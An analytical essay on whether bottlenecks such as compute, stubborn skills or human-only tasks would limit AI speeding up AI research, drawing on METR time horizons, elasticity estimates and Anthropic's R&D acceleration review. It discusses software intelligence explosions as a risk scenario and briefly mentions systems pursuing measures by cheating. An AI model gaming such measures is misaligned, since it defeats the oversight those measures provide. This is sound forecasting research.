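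Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, a small network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular places in a string of 100 binary digits was odd or even. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the total loss fell smoothly.

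The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia family of open models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 over the six smallest sizes, but the seventh didn't fit the curve. If the theory is right, the frequencies of the skills should then fall with an exponent of −1.083. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 correct predictions by the smallest model and grouped those that seemed to depend on the same parameters. Many groups shared a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, which is compatible with the theory only because the measurement is uncertain by at least 0.2. Most predictions also improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump, so each would have to depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and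 that a truly gradual process might be a simpler explanation.

Later work supports parts of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how the loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that the frequencies of positions in games played by AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, also follow a power law, so the third assumption may hold outside language.

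*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of learning more directly, by giving 91 small tasks to partly trained models from four families. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Different models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, even when they had trained on different data (the average rank correlation was 0.81). In 54 of 76 cases, models reached that level on a combined task no earlier than on its parts, so skills seem to build on one another, which the quantization model doesn't account for. But in the other 22 cases, they reached it on the combined task before at least one of the parts, so a model doesn't always need to master the parts first, at least as these tests measured them.

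Sudden jumps are also hard to interpret. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that splitting the loss by groups of examples reveals breakthroughs that the average hides, but that one breakthrough may involve several partly learned skills. The number of modules in a language model therefore remains unknown, and a smooth scaling curve could come from one module or from millions.

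### Long tasks as chains of steps

A model's loss is an average over many predictions, so one missing skill raises it by only a limited amount. But a single uncorrected mistake can ruin a long task, as in Kremer's O-ring model. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, that rises to 90 per cent, and the longest task the system completes at least half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 693.

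METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it should complete successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks mostly involve software. In AXRP's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, says the shortest take a person a few seconds, such as guessing which of several files contains a password. One that takes about eight hours involves repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it. Rein thinks the horizon reflects something like the number of actions a task requires, more than the expertise it takes.

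In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results, in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, as measured in human working time. If T is the 50 per cent horizon, then

chance of completing a task of length t = 2^(−t/T)

The system succeeds half the time on tasks of length T and a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as T, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long.

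Amdahl's law also applies to this model. Suppose a task involves several kinds of steps, and longer tasks contain the same mix. Their failure rates add up, just as the modules' times did, so the same formula gives the growth of the horizon if we replace shares of the time with shares of the failures. If one kind of step initially causes 5 per cent of the failures and never improves, the horizon can grow at most 20-fold.

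So far, no such limit has appeared in METR's software tasks. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

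A 40-hour week is about 22 times o3's horizon. If Ord's model were exactly right, any kind of failure that caused more than 4.6 per cent of o3's failures would have had to become rarer since. The calculation is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but it counts against the idea that a few hard-to-improve modules limit software work.

A general ability to correct mistakes could explain why so many kinds of failure declined together. In its original paper, METR attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An AI system that notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors fails a tenth as often, whatever kind of step they occur in. This ability provides a backup, like Kremer's second pilot, but for every task.

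Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, does not fit all of METR's measurements. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated a 50 per cent horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes. A constant failure rate would imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. A mixture of tasks with different failure rates would produce this pattern, because the system can fail at difficult tasks even when they are short and complete some easier ones even when they are long.

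*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports another departure from a constant failure rate, in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If the rate were constant, a system that completes half of the 30-minute tasks should complete 95 per cent of the two-minute ones. But the 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than the two-minute ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

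The horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its tests had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The rate of growth is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

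### Skills that need separate work

Pretraining accounts for only part of what a finished model can do. OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss distorted the trend. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), so the flat period may have been temporary.

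The most important later stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

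Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much the stages other than pretraining contribute, using reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

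These results are compatible with Pachocki's view, since reinforcement learning may mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already created. But drawing them out takes separate work, which has not helped every skill equally. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures improved roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier ones. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused reinforcement learning on those conditions. However, WeirdML had only about a year of earlier data, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

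Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

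Part of this unevenness reflects what developers have chosen to work on. Rein accepts that focusing on software overstates what AI can do elsewhere, but argues that if the methods are general, developers may find it fairly easy to apply them to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered areas beyond software, such as driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found that time horizons differed by more than a factor of 100 between benchmarks.

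So the second premise, that an improvement to one module does not carry over to others, is partly true of reinforcement learning. The same method works for many skills, but developers may need new practice tasks, tools and ways of checking answers for each one. Good checks are hard to make for a skill like choosing a research direction, because it can take months to learn whether the choice was right. If AI has stubborn modules, they are more likely to be skills like this than arithmetic or programming.

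### A few changes that pay off at scale

If developers had to improve a model's parts one by one, we would expect progress to come from many small innovations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigated where it came from. Earlier researchers had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to pretrain a model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small models to measure each one's effect. Most saved less than half the computation. Together, the innovations made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains, so their effects partly overlapped.

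Two changes become more valuable as computation grows. The first is the switch from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, which compares all the tokens in a passage directly. The second is increasing model size and training data equally, as Hoffmann found developers should, rather than putting more of any extra computation into size, as Kaplan's 2020 paper had recommended.

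| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at the scale of 2023 models |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 times |
| Other changes studied | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues think the total gain could be only 20-fold when training uses much less computation, about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations.

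The large figures are extrapolations. The biggest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2023, and small errors in the measured trend for LSTMs would change the results considerably. The estimates also leave a 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000, which better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens or many small innovations could explain. The experiments don't cover reinforcement learning or anything after 2023.

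If the estimates are roughly right, the largest gains came from changing something that every skill relies on. The transformer improved physics, arithmetic and translation together, without anyone redesigning a separate module for each. That is strong evidence that the fourth premise is false for pretraining. But such changes have been rare, and they bring their full benefit only with more computation, so algorithms and computing power are partly complements. An AI like Maxwell's, with fixed hardware, would gain less from such a change than the historical record suggests. It might also fail to recognise one, because the advantage can look modest in a small experiment.

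### Primate brains

Brains are a rough comparison for AI models. In 2009, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to what one would expect for a primate brain of its size. Among primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain mass, whereas larger rodents have bigger neurons that are further apart. By this measure, the human brain is an enlarged primate brain, so evolution may have produced part of the difference between apes and people by adding more of the same tissue, much as developers enlarge a neural network, without redesigning many modules separately.

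Neuron counts can't show how large that part was. They leave out how the neurons connect, and some brain regions grew more than others during human evolution. People also learn most of what they know from other people, so a modest change in the brain could have had large effects once it made language and teaching possible.

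## When would bottlenecks stop AI from speeding up AI research?

AI research is a system of different kinds of modules. Researchers think of a possible improvement, write code for it, train models to test it, and use the results to judge what to try next. Ideas, code and judgement take mental labour, which AI can increasingly supply. Experiments also take computing power ("compute").

Better AI can supply more and better research labour, which can produce better AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three such feedback loops: improving software, designing better chips, and building more chips. The software loop could be the fastest because it needs no new factories. If it kept accelerating without extra hardware or human staff, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

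Fixed hardware also makes this loop the most vulnerable to bottlenecks. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would have no more compute for experiments than before. And if AI can't do some research tasks, the people who still do them could limit how fast research advances.

### The loop without bottlenecks

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* starts from a standard model of research:

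growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software (the research labour it supplies per unit of compute), E is research effort, and θ is a constant. The higher β is, the more quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. λ is 1 if doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains that duplication matters more in research than in manufacturing because a second team writing the same paper adds almost nothing, while a second factory making the same product doubles output. Copies of a single AI model may be especially prone to having the same ideas.

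If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ > β. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort, and is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. Maxwell's condition about tiers of difficulty amounts to r > 1.

The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test each proposed change and record how much it helps. Epoch AI estimates r for Stockfish at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At 0.83 the feedback loop would gradually weaken, but the true value could be above 1. In four other areas, including computer vision and two kinds of mathematical solver, the central estimates are above 1. Epoch AI gives these estimates less weight because each relies on a single average rate of progress. For the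 whole American economy, r is only about 0.25 to 0.32.

All these estimates assume that researchers' effort is the only input. If faster computers also helped, the estimates overstate how much of the progress was due to researchers. Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have improved at similar rates, as one would expect if software progress depended on hardware.

### Adding compute for experiments

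In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) replace E with a combination of labour and research compute, with an elasticity of substitution σ. They then suppose that an AI can do everything a human researcher does, and ask under what conditions progress would explode with a fixed stock of computers.

| σ between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
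|---|---|
| above 1 | λ > β |
| exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| below 1 | β < 0 |

When σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, so the condition is still r > 1. At σ = 1, the condition also depends on γ, the weight of compute in research. Doubling labour then multiplies research effort by only 2^(1−γ), so r has to exceed 1/(1−γ). If compute and labour have equal weights, r has to exceed 2.

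When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because, if it were true, a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an explosion.

Compute can prevent an explosion even when σ is not below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) assumes that σ is 1 and gives compute a weight of about two-thirds. This cuts the effective returns by about two-thirds, to below 1.

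### Opposite answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to staff. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, though the years they list add up to only 25. If the relative price of compute halves, a company that minimizes its costs should use 2^σ times as much compute per employee.

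The companies increased their compute far more than their staff, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, halving the price of compute leads to six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would be strong substitutes, so limited compute would not prevent an explosion.

However, as models grow, so does the compute needed to test an idea at a realistic size. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which they calculated by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it uses to train its models. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow negative values, so the result is effectively zero. If so, extra researchers wouldn't help without more of these experiments.

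The two versions diverge because compute got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of compute halves, but a near-frontier experiment comes to need ten times as much of it. The experiment now costs five times as much. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. If we count compute, that growing share goes to something that got cheaper, as it would with substitutes, but if we count experiments, it goes to something that got more expensive and that the company can't do without, as it would with complements.

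Whitfill and Wu call research compute their coarsest variable. They assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, so they can't observe how a company responds to having more or fewer of them. They acknowledge that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong. The other data are also rough, since headcounts include product and operations staff and many wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

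The raw-compute estimate rests on better data, but it isn't robust either. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the alternative results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold in their own conditions. They also note that if raw compute were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't change σ, but it changes σ drastically.

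The study therefore gives little reason to favour a high σ over a low one. More usefully, it shows that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

### How fast could research go on fixed computers?

A σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but it may still allow a very large speedup. Tom Davidson calculates the limits in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He assumes that labour and compute have equal weight today, then makes AI labour unlimited while keeping compute fixed.

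| σ | Fastest possible software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Epoch AI had earlier cited an estimate of σ from American manufacturing of about 0.7, and argued that a value that low would soon end a software explosion. Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speedup at somewhere between 2 and 100 times.

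Davidson considers a limit below 10 implausible and doubts even one below 30. With unlimited labour, a company could design every experiment better, stop the failing ones early, run more of them at small scale and optimise every part of its software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment, so estimates from manufacturing may overstate the bottleneck. Davidson's view of the limit is an informed judgement, not a measurement, and Davidson grants that a sceptic could accept a low limit. The limit also depends on the equal weights, since a company with many idle computers and few researchers could gain much more from extra labour.

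Davidson also argues that the economic estimates leave out two things. First, they measure the effect of more workers, but AIs doing research could also become cleverer and think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. Second, most of the estimates cover short periods, when substitution is harder, as it is for energy. Davidson thinks fast AIs could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That is more plausible for software research than for factories, since it doesn't require replacing machines. But the AIs would still have to learn which new ways of working succeed, and some of the experiments needed for that take weeks.

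The most important dispute is about why AI research needs compute. Davidson argues that researchers need it to run experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the amount each experiment requires. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same compute. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because the frontier advances too. Davidson answers that the world has enough compute for fewer near-frontier experiments than it did ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. If such experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed down, but it didn't.

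This is a good argument against a σ of zero. It is weaker against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same years and may have made up for the lost experiments. Small experiments could also miss changes like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Epoch AI considers a software explosion less likely if the most important advances take a lot of compute to demonstrate. In another analysis, Epoch AI calls the net effect on the odds unclear, because earlier studies also used estimates of software progress that were too low. In the Forethought podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss what this means for automated researchers with small experiment budgets.

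Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would therefore matter little early on. The formula only partly supports this, because the bottleneck is mild at first, but by the time labour has grown a thousandfold, progress is only about a third as fast at σ = 0.83 as at σ = 1. With a hundred times as much labour, progress is 6 times as fast at σ = 0.83 and 10 times as fast at σ = 1. With a thousand times as much, it is 10 and 32 times as fast, and with 100,000 times as much, 20 and 316 times as fast.

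In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate the whole process with compute held constant. They conclude that AI progress over a year could easily average more than 3 times its recent pace and might average more than 10 times, but would not reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

### The case for a strong compute bottleneck

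Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think explosive economic growth is possible, but they are more doubtful about an explosion in software alone. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Besiroglu gave several reasons to think that progress in algorithms depends on compute. Traditional software has improved by about 30 per cent a year, close to the pace of hardware. Progress in AI algorithms sped up when companies began to scale up their compute. New algorithms tend to come from companies with many chips, and rarely from universities. Several of the most important algorithms, including the transformer, made better use of hardware.

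The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil answered that compute could still be a bottleneck. If research needs both compute and good ideas, a company can run short of either, and a badly run company will waste its compute. But once AI supplies almost unlimited labour, he said, compute becomes the bottleneck.

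The evidence from universities has a similar weakness. The companies with the most chips also hire many of the best researchers, so we can't tell from this evidence whether chips or researchers matter more.

Patel also cited a survey by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute, and they said about a third as much. If σ is 1, this implies that compute has a weight of about 0.32 (ln 3 / ln 30), half of what Ho and Whitfill assumed. An explosion would then need an r of about 1.5 instead of 3. Most estimates of r for software lie between 0.8 and 4, a range that includes both thresholds, so people who agree on σ can still reach opposite conclusions.

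Erdil objected that a researcher who loses compute still benefits from discoveries made by people who have plenty. Nobody has seen what happens when the whole industry has 30 times less compute, so the survey could understate the importance of compute. The survey also described a shortage of compute with the usual number of researchers, whereas an explosion would bring a huge surplus of researchers. The two cases have the same ratio of labour to compute only if the researchers imagined the shortage correctly.

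### Tasks that only people can do

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, models the bottleneck that remains when AI can do only some of the work. As in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy, the work consists of complementary tasks, and AI can do a growing share of them. The number of people is fixed, and so is the number of computers that run the AI researchers, as distinct from those that run experiments.

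In this model, AI can improve in capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as greater efficiency because Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task.

Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough compute to run AI that does the work of 900 more. The table uses the paper's formula with σ = 0.61, which Tadepalli takes from the GATE model.

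| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour, in researchers | Research capacity, in researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 |
| 50% | 900 | about 420 |
| 50% | unlimited | about 590 |
| 90% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 900 | 1,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, making it vastly more efficient raises capacity only from 420 to 590, because people still have to do the other half, which is Baumol's problem again. Improving its capability instead, so that it can do 90 per cent of the tasks, raises capacity to 1,000. Further gains in capability don't help, because the company has the equivalent of 1,000 researchers in total, and letting AI do more kinds of work only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

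For the same reason, an explosion requires both kinds of improvement to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli measures each with a ratio like r. Each time cumulative research doubles, the efficiency returns are the number of times AI's efficiency doubles, and the capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by the human tasks doubles. The lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up, so both have to exceed 1.

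To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly AI is becoming cheaper at a fixed level of performance. Together they suggest that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 1.07.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none of the longer ones. Based on how long people take to do the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes just under half the growth in horizons to better software, and leaves out the rest because it came from more compute.

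| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, each of which draws the uncertain inputs at random. The 49 per cent is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. An explosion never happens in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

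The capability estimate is weaker than its margin suggests, because the time a task takes is a crude measure of how hard it is to automate. Choosing a research direction may take an afternoon but be harder to automate than a week of programming. If such tasks make up even a few per cent of research and AI doesn't learn to do them, the share of research that humans do stops shrinking and the capability condition eventually fails.

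The model also leaves out compute for experiments, as Tadepalli stresses, so AI could satisfy both conditions and still reach the ceiling in Whitfill and Wu's model. But the model may also understate what AI could do, because AI never takes over all research in it, and judgement better than any human's counts only as higher efficiency.

### How much depends on σ

Learning the exact value of σ would remove only about 2 per cent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations, whereas learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent. In Whitfill and Wu's model, σ determines the outcome because the bottleneck, compute, never shrinks, while Tadepalli's bottleneck shrinks as AI takes over more tasks. Even at σ = 0, the capability returns would be about 1.35, still above 1.

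But σ has a large effect on how much research is possible at a given level of automation. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks and its labour is unlimited. The earlier ceiling formula then limits research capacity to 10 times that of the human staff alone if σ is 0, and to about 370 times if σ is 0.61. Someone who knew only that a company had automated 90 per cent of its research tasks would therefore know very little about how far its research could speed up.

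The higher ceiling is also hard to reach. At σ = 0.61, getting halfway to it takes about 700 times as much AI labour as human labour. The ceiling also assumes that everyone can move to the remaining tasks, but few programmers may be able to choose research directions as well as the people who do it now. If each task kept only its original staff, the ceiling would be about 37 times instead of 370.

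Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI can learn research judgement too. One reader said that much of AI research consists of turning vague goals into measures that a system can pursue without cheating. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss, how many open mathematical problems a model solves, and how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. A study that Patel commissioned found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better network designs did. Most of the gain from data came from new ways to filter or generate it, which is ordinary work for AI researchers and needs no outside experts.

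If Patel is right, AI may rely less on people to judge its results, but it will still need compute to produce them. For example, anyone can check a model's pretraining loss, but only after someone has trained the model. Replacing human judgement with measurement could therefore move the bottleneck from people to experiments.

### How likely is an explosion?

In April 2025, Davidson tentatively estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements would do as much within a single year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, without new hardware. In a November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil put the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The odds are similar, but the claims are different. Davidson set no deadline for when that year would come, while Erdil's estimate also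 depends on how soon AI can do the research.

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, argued that the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that AI could improve itself by many orders of magnitude with fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. He didn't claim to know that compute would stop the loop. Kokotajlo put the chance of such improvement above 50 per cent. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

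Better evidence would have to come from experiments on AI research. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams different compute budgets at random, testing how the value of new algorithms changes with scale, and measuring how much progress comes from data. Besiroglu said that some companies already give their pretraining teams different amounts of compute and staff, but have not published the results. Even those results might settle little, because no company has had a reason to try having a thousand times as many researchers share the same computers.

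## Has AI-assisted AI research run into bottlenecks so far?

AI companies give their researchers far more AI labour than they did two years ago, so their recent progress is an early test of the bottleneck argument. If other parts of research were already limiting progress, the extra labour should hardly have sped it up.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, holding about 15 interviews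 and studying data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were instead about 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

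### How firm is the doubling?

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only errors in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less closely tuned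 to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The estimated change in pace depends heavily on the choice of trend line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader, refitted METR's chart with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable family of models than its Opus line, and found that the slope after the jump was 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. A jump from a better family of models would not by itself mean that research had become faster. METR considered a jump with no lasting change in slope and found it less plausible with newer, unreleased models included. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

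METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR says this attribution is substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

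METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including details of particular bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore hardly check the finding that matters most to the bottleneck argument. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep other developers from speeding up. That is believable, since rivals could use a list of what slows down a leading company to decide where to work.

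Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August, the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

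All of this is about AI that helps human researchers. METR reports that AI working on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

### A sharper break in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows a much larger change. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

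If OpenAI measures loss in the usual units, these rates mean that the probability a model typically gives to the correct next token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the break and 17 per cent a year after it. The fitted line falls by about 0.12 in the nine months after February 2026, compared with about 0.07 in the previous three years.

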